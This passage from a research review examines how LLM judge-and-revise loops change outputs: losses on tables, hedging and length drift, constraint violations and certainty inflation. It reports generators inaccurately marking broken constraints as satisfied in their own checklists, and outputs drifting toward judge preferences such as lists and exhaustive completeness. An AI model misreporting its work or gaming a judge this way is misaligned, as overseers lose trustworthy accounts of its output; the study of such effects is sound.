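The reduction in severe losses was significant on the financial tables (*p* = 0.0023) but not on the mixed documents (*p* = 0.125), where there were few severe losses to prevent. The instruction did not improve the average table. It may also stop preventing severe losses when the judge's report is included. In an earlier run on 99 financial tables with the report, the severe-loss rate was 11.1% without the instruction and 12.1% with it. Kim treats that result as exploratory, partly because more outputs were cut off in some conditions than in others.

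The mean loss did not replicate. Two later reruns of unconstrained revision gave mean changes of +0.0000 and +0.0007, compared with −0.0122 in the earlier experiment. Kim suspects that differences between the two services that hosted the model caused the discrepancy, but could not confirm this. The *p*-value for the original decline (below 10⁻⁷) reflects how consistent the loss was across tables in one run and does not account for variation between runs. The effect of the preservation instruction is firmer evidence than the size of the decline, because both conditions started from the same outputs.

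### A generator with more room to improve

Kim also tested other generators with the same Gemini judge on 100 financial tables. The loop raised Claude Haiku 4.5's mean TEDS by 0.092, from a starting score of 0.568. Picking the best version every time would have raised it by 0.128. The judge's choices for Haiku also beat random ones under all three tie-breaking rules. Kimi K2.6 started at 0.856, with only 0.018 to gain, and lost 0.064. Changes for GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were not significant.

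Across the six generators, including Gemini, room for improvement and net effect had a rank correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because the last version can never beat the best one, so a large gain requires a lot of room. Still, Haiku's result fits the self-correction formula of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in which weak first answers gain from revision and strong ones lose. Haiku's result may also reflect the content of Gemini's reports. Gemini's first outputs on these tables scored 0.788, so its complaints could have given Haiku a better reading of the image. A no-report control with Haiku as the generator would separate these explanations.

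### Comparing two versions directly

Asking a judge which of two texts is better, instead of scoring each separately, removes most ties. When Landesberg did this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 nearly always named a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. It could therefore tell many of these answers apart, even though it had given them equal scores.

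In Kim's study, the judge seems to have had little ability to pick the better version. It compared the eight versions of each table in a knockout tournament, judging each pair in both orders. When the versions differed, its choice agreed with TEDS 48.4% of the time on the financial tables and 49.1% on the mixed documents, about the same as chance. The tournament's winners were significantly worse than random picks on the financial tables and slightly better on the mixed documents.

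The studies compared different kinds of candidates. Landesberg's pairs often came from different models or system prompts, and 500 of them included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the 61.2%. More than half of Kim's comparisons were between identical pieces of HTML. That is only part of the explanation, because the tournament did no better than chance even for tables with at least four distinct versions. Kim also generated eight independent versions of 40 tables, and the judge's scores again failed to beat a random choice. The judge's criterion is the more likely obstacle. If the judge prefers merged headings where the reference has ordinary cells, a direct comparison will select merged headings more reliably.

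Landesberg's larger gain also shrank or reversed with more candidates. When the judge compared every pair among four answers, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3%, against 26.2% with separate scores, and GPT-5 recovered 68.6%, against 79.8%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% is also far above its 21.0% in the main study, so recovery depends strongly on the prompts and candidates.

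Comparison works better when one candidate contains an identifiable mistake. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B each wrote eight independent solutions to mathematics, general knowledge and chess problems. Smaller models then compared pairs of solutions on separate aspects, such as logical soundness. They judged each pair in both orders and could express no preference. This method gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of generator and task. In one example, two solutions count the ways to arrange seven numbers around a circle. One gives 8 and the other 56, and reading them side by side exposes the missing factor of seven. Comparing two revisions of a table or an essay may not expose any such mistake.

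### The first output as a baseline

Recovery measured from a random pick can make a harmful loop look useful. On Kim's financial tables, choosing the highest score and the earliest version in a tie gives

(−0.0062 − (−0.0143)) / (0.0186 − (−0.0143)) ≈ 25%

which is close to Landesberg's 21%. Yet the chosen tables were worse than the first outputs. A random choice is a reasonable baseline for independent drafts, none of which has a special status. In a revision loop, the first output is already available before anyone pays for a judge, and any selection rule should have to beat it.

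Some designs therefore allow the existing version to be kept. In *Autoreason*, by SHL0MS and Hermes Agent (2026), judges without access to the loop's history rank three candidates in each round: the unchanged text, a critical revision and a combination of the two. The ranks determine the winner. The unchanged text can win, but the judges still have to rank it first when it is the best. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), which translates mathematics into a form that a proof checker can read, replaces the kept version only if a candidate passes fixed checks, some of which the proof checker runs.

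For tables, Kim suggests a program that detects changes in rows, cells and merges. In the 99-table run, 23 of the 27 severe drops between one version and the next came with a change in structure. But the program would need to do more than reject every structural change, because 73% of them were not followed by a drop of more than 0.05, and some real errors are structural.

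## Changes in length, hedging and format

A program can count the words, bullet points and cautious phrases in a text. These counts take little compute and do not depend on a judge's taste, so they are useful for tracking how a text changes from round to round, though they do not measure whether it improves. In most of the studies below, another agent or a fixed prompt asked for the revision, and the generator received no score. These studies therefore show mainly how revision affects style, which is the baseline for measuring any further effect of a judge.

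### Hedging in reports by agent teams

In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of language models write business reports on 43 gaming laptops from product listings and customer reviews. In each team, a Researcher gathered facts, an Analyst looked for patterns, a Writer drafted the report, a Critic checked it and a Manager coordinated the work. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, filled the roles at random.

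Two teams reported on each laptop, with the same models in the same roles. In one team, the Manager could only comment, while in the other it could return work up to twice with instructions on what to fix. The Manager gave no scores. After the reports were finished, all five models scored them as outside judges.

| Text | Number of texts | Mean length in words | Hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
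| Report from the team without revision | 43 | 1,036 | 3.30 |
| First draft from the team with revision | 43 | 1,005 | 3.57 |
| First draft, only runs with a second draft | 31 | 1,000 | 3.50 |
| Second draft, same runs | 31 | 1,038 | 5.45 |

Before any revision, the two teams' texts did not differ significantly in hedging, length or variety of vocabulary. The second drafts had 1.95 more hedges per 1,000 words than the first drafts from the same runs, and were 38 words longer. The effect size for hedging (*d*, the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) was 0.833, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

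The two drafts in each comparison come from the same run, with the same laptop, models and roles, so none of these can explain the rise in hedging. The Manager chose which drafts to send back, but those drafts contained about as much hedging as first drafts in general, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the rise either. The growth in length is not visible from the finished reports alone, which averaged 1,036 words for one team and 1,046 for the other, because the second team's first drafts happened to be slightly shorter.

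The Writer changed little of its text between drafts. In the median revision, 88% of the new draft's words came from the old draft in the same order, and none of the 34 revisions was a substantial rewrite. Agachan and colleagues conclude that the Writer complied with criticism by softening its claims and adding qualifications, without reconsidering the analysis.

The experiment can't show that the Manager's instructions caused this, because it had no condition in which the Writer revised without them. The Writer also had new information by the second draft. In all 31 runs, the Critic had already reviewed the first draft and could label its claims as verified, partly verified or unverified. The Writer should hedge a claim if the review shows that its support is weak.

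### What a word list can't tell

Agachan and colleagues counted hedges with a fixed list of 51 words and 18 phrases, such as "may", "could" and "suggests". This method can't distinguish warranted hedges from evasive ones. "The hinge may be weak" is a fair summary if two of a laptop's ten reviewers complain about a broken hinge, but evasive if all ten do, and the program counts one hedge in both cases. Telling them apart would require checking each claim against the reviews, which the researchers did not do. Polishing a text may also do harm by removing a hedge that a claim needs.

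The argument that the extra hedging is harmful depends on the outside judges. In the team that could revise, writing clarity tended to be 0.14 points lower on a five-point scale for each time the Manager sent work back. Excluding three runs in which the Manager asked for more revisions than the limit allowed reduces the difference to 0.07 points. Two people also compared the teams' reports for 20 laptops without knowing which team had written them. They preferred the team without revision in 21 of 39 decided choices, close to an even split.

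Controlling for length also weakens one of the hedging results. Across the 43 runs of the team with revision, each request from the Manager was associated with 1.74 more hedges per 1,000 words (*p* = 0.006). Adjusting for report length reduces this to 0.74 (*p* = 0.124). Some laptops may have led to both longer, more cautious reports and more requests from the Manager, in which case the unadjusted figure is too high. But revision itself adds words, so the adjustment may also remove part of the requests' effect on hedging. Comparing drafts within a run avoids the differences between laptops, and Agachan and colleagues rightly treat that comparison as the stronger evidence.

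### Twelve turns without a score

Revision requests can also come from a fixed prompt, which is even simpler than a Manager. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) gave four models 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each wrote an answer and then revised it eleven times in response to the same request. Some requests were vague ("improve it", "make it better" or "refine it"), while others named a goal, such as novelty or readability. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the texts afterwards and gave the models no feedback.

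To measure movement in meaning, a separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, *V*(*t*) for turn *t*. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. With cos for the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, the study defines:

drift from origin at turn *t* = 1 − cos(*V*(1), *V*(*t*))

volatility at turn *t* = 1 − cos(*V*(*t* − 1), *V*(*t*))

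growth factor at turn *t* = size at turn *t* / size at turn 1

Size is measured in words for ideas and mathematics, and in lines for code. Turn 1 is round 0. Drift and volatility are both 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Drift here includes changes the prompt asked for, such as a more novel idea.

When the prompt asked Claude for more novel ideas, each turn changed the idea only slightly, with volatility between 0.21 and 0.24, but drift from the first idea reached 0.73. In one run, Claude began with a swarm of small sensors for mapping ocean currents. By turn 3 it was proposing quantum-entangled organisms that sense the past and future, and by turn 12 it was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Gemini's scores for these ideas rose from 6 to 9 out of 10 on originality and fell from 5 to 1 on feasibility. Asking for practicality had the opposite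 effect, and Claude's ideas reached near-perfect feasibility scores by turn 8.

Code changed less in meaning but grew enormously. The table gives Claude's growth factors at turn 12.

| Request | Code, in lines | Mathematics, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Improve it | 24.0 | 1.7 |
| Make it better | 43.7 | 3.3 |
| Refine it | 44.2 | 1.4 |
| Make the code faster | 13.9 | |
| Make the code more readable | 9.8 | |
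| Explain each step in more detail | | 6.2 |
| Give another method | | 1.8 |

Code still grew when the request had a definite goal, but it grew less. Under "make it better", Claude's code was 2.5 times its original length after one revision and 44 times after four, then levelled off, perhaps partly because answers were limited to 10,000 tokens. The wording of the vague request also mattered, but not consistently. "Refine it" kept Claude's ideas closest to the original but produced its longest code, while for GPT-OSS-20B it produced less code than the other two vague requests.

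The added code did not improve unit-test results. Pass rates for Claude and GPT-OSS-20B peaked at the first turn, at 90% in Claude's best case, and often fell to almost zero by the fourth. The study's design probably made this decline worse, because from turn 2 onwards each model saw only its previous answer and the request to revise, without the original problem. Without the problem in its prompt, a model can easily change a variable name or an output format that the tests require. Most judge-and-revise loops keep the task in the prompt, so this study is a poor guide to how much their pass rates decline.

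Javaji and colleagues found that, in mathematics, asking for more detail helped most. By the last turn, it had brought Claude to 76% correct and Llama to 82%, while asking for another method often left models below 20%. Some of the added length may therefore have improved the answers. But Llama averaged only 6.9% at turn 1, and the researchers had selected these olympiad problems for difficulty. Such a large gain by an 8-billion-parameter model needs a second check, because Gemini marked the answers, with the correct ones in its prompt.

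The study is useful for understanding judge-and-revise loops mainly because it shows that texts can become many times longer without a judge, so when a text grows in such a loop, the judge may not be the cause. The rice advice also became less concise over ten rounds without a judge.

### Texts that settle and texts that become alike

Repeated revision does not necessarily make a text longer. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times, again with a fixed prompt and no judge. They measured how much each round changed a text by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version.

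With random sampling turned down to its minimum, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the model's default setting, the average change in the round after *t* earlier revisions closely followed

0.0585 × e^(−0.923*t*) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks by about 60% with each round, which leaves small edits to around 0.7% of the text. When Gemini 3.5 Flash later compared versions of ten abstracts, it preferred the last version every time and rated it more concise than the original.

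The instructions probably explain much of the difference from the twelve-turn study. Wu and colleagues asked for concise prose and told the model to preserve every claim, method and number. The instruction "Make it better" sets no such limit, and code always has room for another function or error message. The models also differed, so the two studies can't show how much each factor contributed.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how much each of up to five revisions helped to identify the correct answers to test questions, and found that nearly all the gain came from the first, whether a model revised its own answer or another model's. In *GIER* (2025), a model revised its answers to fill gaps it had found in them. On questions about privacy policies, its answers captured more of the relevant sentences with each round, but a growing share of the sentences in them were irrelevant.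 This padding can be measured, but a word count alone would not distinguish it from useful detail.

Wu and colleagues measured whether texts settled, meaning that each became like its previous version. They did not measure loss of variety, in which texts on different subjects become more like one another. Repetition within one chain is a third effect. In the twelve-turn study, Llama's final ideas under the novelty prompt were over 16 times as long as its first ones, but only 8.4% of their two- and three-word phrases were new to the conversation. Claude's texts grew about fourfold under the same prompt, and 84% of their phrases were new.

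There is less evidence on how variety changes with a judge in the loop. In *Recipes for Creativity*, Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026) ran a search for new recipes in which one Meta model generated candidates and the same model or a smaller one scored them to guide the next iteration. After 30 iterations, the recipes' creativity scores were comparable to those of winning entries from a human baking contest, but adding more cycles brought no clear gain. The researchers suggest that a judge that rewards well-formed but conservative recipes could make the search settle on competent, unsurprising ones. They also suggest that the search may have explored a wider range than the contest recipes. Testing these explanations would require measuring the distances between recipes at each iteration, under judges with different criteria.

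A judge can also limit drift. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) gives an example in which repeated refinement without a judge made an answer more verbose. When a judge could accept or reject each revision, later versions beat earlier ones more often, and the loop stopped once revisions no longer helped. Rejecting revisions may matter more here than giving feedback on them.

### What judges prefer

Judges have measurable preferences about presentation. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), by a team from Microsoft and Yonsei University, identifies them in two steps. The team first collects cases in which a judge and people choose differently between two answers, and looks for features that explain the disagreement. They then take cases in which the judge and people agree, rewrite an answer to add one of those features, and record how often the judge changes its choice. Starting from agreement makes these reversals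 easier to interpret because the judge's original choice matched people's.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a study that drew on 1,830 "unanimous mismatches" between people's assessments and the models' judgments. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed GPT-4o's choice in 39.4% of cases. The mean reversal rate was 28.6% for lists, 15.4% for a professional tone and 8.3% for technical jargon. A statistical correction that needs no retraining removed about 31.8% of the shifts.

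These rates reflect more than the judges' stylistic preferences. A comprehensive list may also contain more information than the prose it replaces. Verdicts also vary by chance, as GPT-4.1's did on about a fifth of prompts in Yorke's test. The 8% reversal rate for jargon could therefore be mostly noise, but the 39.4% rate for lists is less likely to be.

Other tests gave similar results for format but less consistent results for length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared five judge models and found that most preferred text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose. This bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across judges, while the order of the answers had an effect of at most 0.04. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred longer answers (+0.24 to +0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04).

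GPT-4o can be neutral on length on average and still often reverse its choice when length changes, as it did 36.6% of the time in *Auditing the Judge*. This could happen if a longer answer gains its vote in some cases and loses it in as many others. A developer who wants to know whether a loop might push a model toward longer or shorter answers needs the average preference, because the reversal rate doesn't show direction. Newer or stronger judges are not necessarily free of bias either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found strong models still susceptible to several of the 12 biases it tested.

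### From a judge's taste to a generator's style

Evidence that a judge prefers lists is not evidence that a generator working with that judge will write more of them. The preference needs a route into the text, and selection is the simplest. Suppose a generator writes a list 30% of the time, and a judge picks the list in 80% of comparisons between a list and equally good prose. If the loop produces two independent drafts and keeps the winner, the share of lists rises to

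0.30² + 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 43%

The generator has not changed at all, and its next draft is still a list 30% of the time.

The other route is through the judge's feedback, and it can fail at more points. The judge may favour lists when scoring but never mention format in its feedback, or the generator may ignore the feedback. Generators do often act on feedback, though. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, found that when a grader marked a project down on some point, the writer changed the relevant file in 76% of cases. But those changes may not have followed the grader's preferences, and the writer may have made them for other reasons.

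Soumik's results suggest a direct test. The same generator could revise the same drafts three times, once with reports from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores longer answers higher, once with reports from Claude Sonnet 4, which scores shorter answers higher, and once with no report. If the judges' length biases drive the change, the first two sets of revisions should differ in length. If all three sets grow by the same amount, the cause is revision itself.

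The agent-team study gives a reason to doubt that a judge's taste carries over so simply to the drafts revised under its feedback. Outside judges scored reports lower for conciseness when the team had revision (3.98, against 4.18 without it), and the gap remained after adjusting for length. Four of the five judge models also served as Managers. As judges, they marked down wordy reports on average, but when they sent work back as Managers, the new drafts were longer and more hedged.

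## Changes in facts, constraints and meaning

A revision can change a text's claims without changing its length or tone. Word counts don't show such changes, so researchers compare the revised text with its source, a reference or a list of constraints.

### Clinical notes that became more complete

In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Gemma-3-4B, write clinical notes from 250 synthetic doctor-patient conversations. They had fine-tuned it on 9,250 other conversations and their notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each note on factual support, completeness and whether information was in the right section. If a note failed, Gemma received a list of problems and revised it, for up to five drafts in total.

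The judge accepted 67 first drafts, which left 183 notes to revise. The completeness score rose in 176 of them, by an average of 17.3 percentage points. But after revision, 165 of the 183 overlapped less with the conversation's reference note, which neither model saw during the loop. The measure of overlap was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

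The judge scores completeness by checking whether a note includes the key facts from the conversation, such as symptoms, diagnoses and medications, so listing everything is the surest way to a high score. The reference notes are more selective. They average 82.5% on completeness, and 66% of them score below the 90% needed for acceptance, so a generator that reproduced them word for word would fail on most of them.

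Fatehi and colleagues also checked whether revision had lowered the overlap or whether the notes that needed revising were different from the start. For this they used ROUGE-1, a simpler measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1. The notes that passed at once scored 0.718. The other notes scored 0.705 before any revision, so selection explains 0.013 of the final gap between the two groups. Revision then lowered the second group's score by another 0.031. Averaged over all 250 notes, that is a fall of

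183/250 × 0.031 ≈ 0.023

which matches the drop from 0.709 for first drafts to 0.686 for final ones. The experiment had no no-report control, however, so the 0.031 combines the effect of the judge's reports with the effect of rewriting as such.

Lower overlap does not prove that a note got worse. Adding a symptom that the reference leaves out lowers the overlap even if a doctor would want to know about it. The generator was also trained on notes in the same style as the references, so its first drafts were unusually close to them and most changes would lower the overlap. First drafts by GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored only 0.568 on ROUGE-1, yet the judge accepted 75% of them, compared with 27% of Gemma's. The references have faults too, as the judge found serious claims in nine of them that the conversation did not support, including a medication nobody had mentioned. No clinician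 rated the notes, so it is unclear whether the more complete versions would be more useful to a doctor.

The judge flagged 26 serious unsupported claims in the first drafts and 6 in the final ones. These counts are not an independent measure of improvement, because the loop kept revising until the same judge stopped flagging problems. The judge's score for putting information in the right section fell from 0.803 to 0.777.

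Fatehi and colleagues originally let the generator rewrite the whole note each time. When it added missing facts to one section, it sometimes damaged another, for example by copying the treatment plan word for word into the assessment. Asking it to preserve the good sections did not work well enough, so they had the program copy from the previous draft every section that the judge had not flagged. Under blind feedback in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, similar side effects broke many constraints that had already been satisfied.

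A generator revising for a judge seems to keep its facts accurate more often when it can look them up. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the raw results of ten research projects and had them revise a draft paper for four rounds. In half of the runs, a Sonnet 5.5 reviewer criticised the draft and the loop kept the best of three candidates per round. In the other half, the generator received only a general request to revise and the loop kept a random candidate. The 40 final drafts contained 1,192 new or changed numbers, and almost all were correct values that the generators had calculated from the data. In Pan and colleagues' essay loop, the generator had no source for the personal examples that the judge asked for, and it invented them.

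### Research proposals that outgrew their briefs

The other studies of repeated revision in this section had no LLM judge in the loop, so they show how content changes when a model only receives requests. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 research briefs and asked for a study proposal on each. Every brief set five to eight hard constraints, such as resource limits and minimum sample sizes. In the system prompt, Kruthof told the models to stay faithful to the brief and prefer simple designs. LLM judges scored the final proposals from 0 to 4.

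| Condition | Prompts after the first | Adherence to constraints | Unneeded complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | None | 3.77 | 0.16 |
| Neutral | "Continue", over six turns | 3.66 | 0.67 |
| Pressure | Requests for more novelty, a stronger design and another component, over six turns | 3.45 | 1.65 |
| Checkpointed | The same requests, with a review of the brief after turns 2 and 4 | 3.46 | 1.64 |

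Claude Opus 4.6 gave all of these scores except those for Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals in the neutral and checkpointed conditions, which GPT-5.4 scored. Because GPT-5.4 is a stricter judge, the table understates the difference between the neutral and pressure conditions. When the same judges scored both conditions, adherence was 0.325 points lower under pressure. The extra turns alone do not explain this drop, although even the prompt "Continue" made the proposals more complex.

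All seven models wrote more complex proposals under pressure. These proposals contained an average of 14.6 methodological elements, compared with 9.7 in proposals written in a single turn. Length alone did not explain the higher complexity scores.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, and it nearly always could. The brief was still in the prompt, so the model didn't have to remember them. Under pressure, the share of final proposals that stretched or broke at least one constraint despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

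The damage counted in these rates was usually minor. Opus rated about nine in ten of the affected proposals as stretching a constraint without clearly violating it. Between 2.6% and 15.2% of individual constraints were unsatisfied, depending on the model.

Reminding the models of the brief helped some of them. The share of affected proposals fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama. The reminders also came late for some models. When Kruthof had Opus score each of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's turns, 42% of Gemini's proposals already departed from a constraint at turn 1 and 79% did at turn 2, when the first reminder came.

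Part of the loss may reflect the latest request. A user who asks for another component may be willing to spend more, and proposals failed to meet resource limits more often than any other type of constraint (19.8%, compared with 2.5% for prohibitions). But GPT-5.4 received the same requests and, on Opus's scores, kept to the brief in more than nine runs out of ten. A judge that scores novelty or rigour could send the generator very similar requests, and a loop that tracks only those scores would not show when a proposal exceeds its budget.

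### Small edits that add up

Large changes in meaning can also build up from edits that look harmless individually. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to make offensive or unclear arguments from online debates more appropriate. During training, classifiers (small models that sort texts into categories) rewarded edits that kept a sentence's meaning and improved the argument as a whole. The trained model then edited 225 arguments repeatedly, each time starting from its latest version. The researchers stopped after 11 rounds, when the share of arguments that a classifier labelled appropriate had levelled off. The classifier influenced the model's training and the stopping point, but it gave the model no feedback between rounds.

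Between the first round and the last, the share of edits that stayed close enough to the sentence they changed fell by only 0.068. The similarity of the whole argument to the original fell by 0.243, while the share labelled appropriate rose by 0.240. Each edit had to resemble only the latest version of its sentence, so a series of acceptable edits could still make the argument very different from the original. Claude's research ideas changed in the same way over twelve turns in Javaji and colleagues' study.

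When three native speakers compared revised versions of 100 arguments, the version from round 11 nevertheless ranked first in 82% of cases and the version from round 1 in 9%. They were judging overall quality, so a clear, polite argument could rank first even if its original author would no longer agree with it. Some loss of similarity is also intended, since removing an insult changes the text. Raters would have to compare each claim with the original to find out whether the arguments still made their authors' points.

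### Polishing and certainty

Changing a single word, such as "may" or "often", can alter a claim. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested this with three synthetic paragraphs of carefully hedged research results. They asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to make each paragraph "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". After one round of revision, a program checked each output for numbers that the data did not support, added superlatives and missing hedges. It found at least one of these problems in each of the 45 revisions. GPT-4o-mini added 54 superlatives in 30 revisions, while GPT-5.2 added only two in 15, but both removed more than three hedges per revision on average.

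With rules that tied every claim to the supplied evidence, neither model added a superlative, but 28 of the 45 revisions still drifted, mainly by losing hedges. The 45 out of 45 result is less general than it looks, because all the revisions came from the same three paragraphs and a request to be compelling invites stronger claims. The program also counted only the hedges on a list, so it could record a loss where the model had expressed the same doubt in other words.

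Models tend to make claims more certain when they rewrite a text, even when nobody asks for a more compelling one. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini compared the certainty of each pair without knowing which text was the original, and its judgments matched the average human rating more closely than a typical individual rater's did. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For example, one radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a scan finding, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

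Repetition made this worse for the radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Belem and colleagues point out that the radiology sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty as the scientific findings, which left more for later rounds to remove.

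### Why some revisions add hedges

These results seem to conflict with the agent-team experiment, in which second drafts contained more hedges than first drafts. The direction of the change may depend on what the revision prompt asks for or what the rubric rewards. No study has tested this directly, but the existing results allow a rough check.

| Request | Study | Change in hedging or certainty |
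|---|---|---|
| Fix the flaws a Manager has named | Agachan and colleagues | 1.95 more hedges per 1,000 words |
| Make the text more compelling | Jha and colleagues | About 3.4 hedges removed per revision |
| The same, with rules about evidence | Jha and colleagues | About 0.9 hedges removed per revision |
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | Belem and colleagues | Certainty rose 1.4 times as often as it fell |
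| The same, with instructions to preserve meaning and certainty | Belem and colleagues | Certainty rose about as often as it fell |

Comparisons within each study are the best evidence for this interpretation, because the models and source texts stay the same while the instructions change. In both studies, asking for caution or fidelity reduced the shift towards certainty but did not make individual texts reliable. Even with every instruction in place, about 40% of the paraphrases in Belem and colleagues' test raised or lowered the level of certainty.

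The agent teams also fit this pattern. The Manager's prompt required specific instructions on what the Writer must fix, and the Critic could mark claims as unverified. Adding "may" is an easy way to respond to that label. Some of the labels could have been wrong, because the Critic's tool assigned them by how closely a claim resembled the customer reviews. A sound conclusion drawn from several reviews might not resemble any one of them, and the Writer might then hedge it unnecessarily.

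But the instructions cannot fully explain the increase in certainty, because it also occurred in the plain paraphrases, where nobody had asked for it. Many models seem to add certainty by default, though Llama 3.3 70B tended to reduce it in radiology reports. The starting texts matter as well, since Jha and colleagues chose heavily hedged paragraphs, which gave the models many hedges to remove.

Agachan and colleagues instead explain the hedging as deference to the Manager. Having the Manager criticize the text as too cautious could distinguish the two explanations. The Writer should hedge less if it follows the content of the criticism, and more if it softens its text after any criticism.

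A judge's scores may also favour different changes from those its written comments request. In *Style over Substance?*, by Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference papers in a confident style and a cautious one, with instructions to keep the scientific content unchanged. Six models then reviewed the versions separately and consistently favoured the confident ones. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions, so the models may largely have been penalising heavy hedging. If a revision loop used such a judge, the comments could ask for more caution while the scores led the loop to select the least cautious draft.

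### Whether judges notice

In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested whether judges notice when a revision changes a claim. Working outside a loop, Kaliutau altered one qualifier in each of 80 short passages, for example from "roughly" to "exactly". In one condition, nothing else changed. In another, Gemma 4 31B also rewrote the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four judges compared each new version with the original and decided whether the meaning was the same. The correct answer was always no, so the table counts mistakes.

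| Judge | Approved the altered word alone | Approved it inside a rewrite | Approved the same rewrite, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a verdict in both conditions, the broader rewrite raised mistaken approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. The checklist, which required judges to check each factual claim and its qualifications, including frequency and scope, reduced mistaken approvals by 24 to 76 points.

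Some judges identified the change but approved the text anyway. DeepSeek rejected a passage in which the only change was from "often" to "always". It approved the full rewrite of the same passage, describing that change as minor, but rejected the rewrite when given the checklist. DeepSeek had already identified the change without the checklist, so in this case the checklist seems to have changed its standard.

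These figures may overstate the checklist's precision. A review of 24 rewrites found possible changes of meaning beyond the planted one in 20 of them, so a judge could have rejected a rewrite because of one of those instead. The test also included no full rewrites known to preserve every claim, so it can't measure how often the checklist would make a judge reject a good revision. In a loop, these false rejections would lead to more rewriting.

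A judge's score can also stay high even when its review mentions a wrong fact. Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper, then had three Claude models review the altered papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted the wrong numbers, but the scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. Quoting a number in a summary does not prove that the reviewer knew it was wrong. The scores also responded weakly to evidence, since removing the experiments section and every table lowered each reviewer's scores by less than 10 points. A loop that passes on only the score would give the generator almost no sign of the errors.

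Human raters caught more of the broken constraints in Kruthof's proposals than the judge did. In 486 checks of individual constraints, they recorded 27 clear violations and the judge recorded none. For the 67 proposals that both scored, the human adherence score was 1.11 points lower under pressure than in the single-shot condition, while the judge's was 0.42 points lower.

The generators were no better at checking themselves. Five of the models often ended their proposals with a checklist of the constraints, as the prompt requested. In 229 cases the checklist included a constraint that the judge considered stretched or broken, and the models marked 223 of these as satisfied and none as failed. A judge that reads such a checklist may take it as evidence that the constraints were met. Kruthof's human raters saw the proposals without the checklists.

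A program can check numbers. Nguyen and Bagci had the writer attach a short calculation to every number, and a program reran it on the raw data after each edit. The check removed every planted error when it ran automatically, but when it was an optional tool, their main writer left as many errors as with no check. The program confirms that a number follows from its calculation, but not that the calculation fits the sentence. For example, a count of 14 data series would pass even if the sentence was about the 12 distinct ones.

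## When the judge shapes prompts, rankings and trained models

In the loops described so far, the generator adapts to the judge only within a single task. It starts the next task with the same prompt and weights, so a comment that made one essay worse doesn't affect the next. But developers also use judges' scores to rewrite prompts, compare competing systems and train models, and the adaptation then carries over to later tasks. One error in the judge can therefore change outputs that the judge never scores.

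### Prompts

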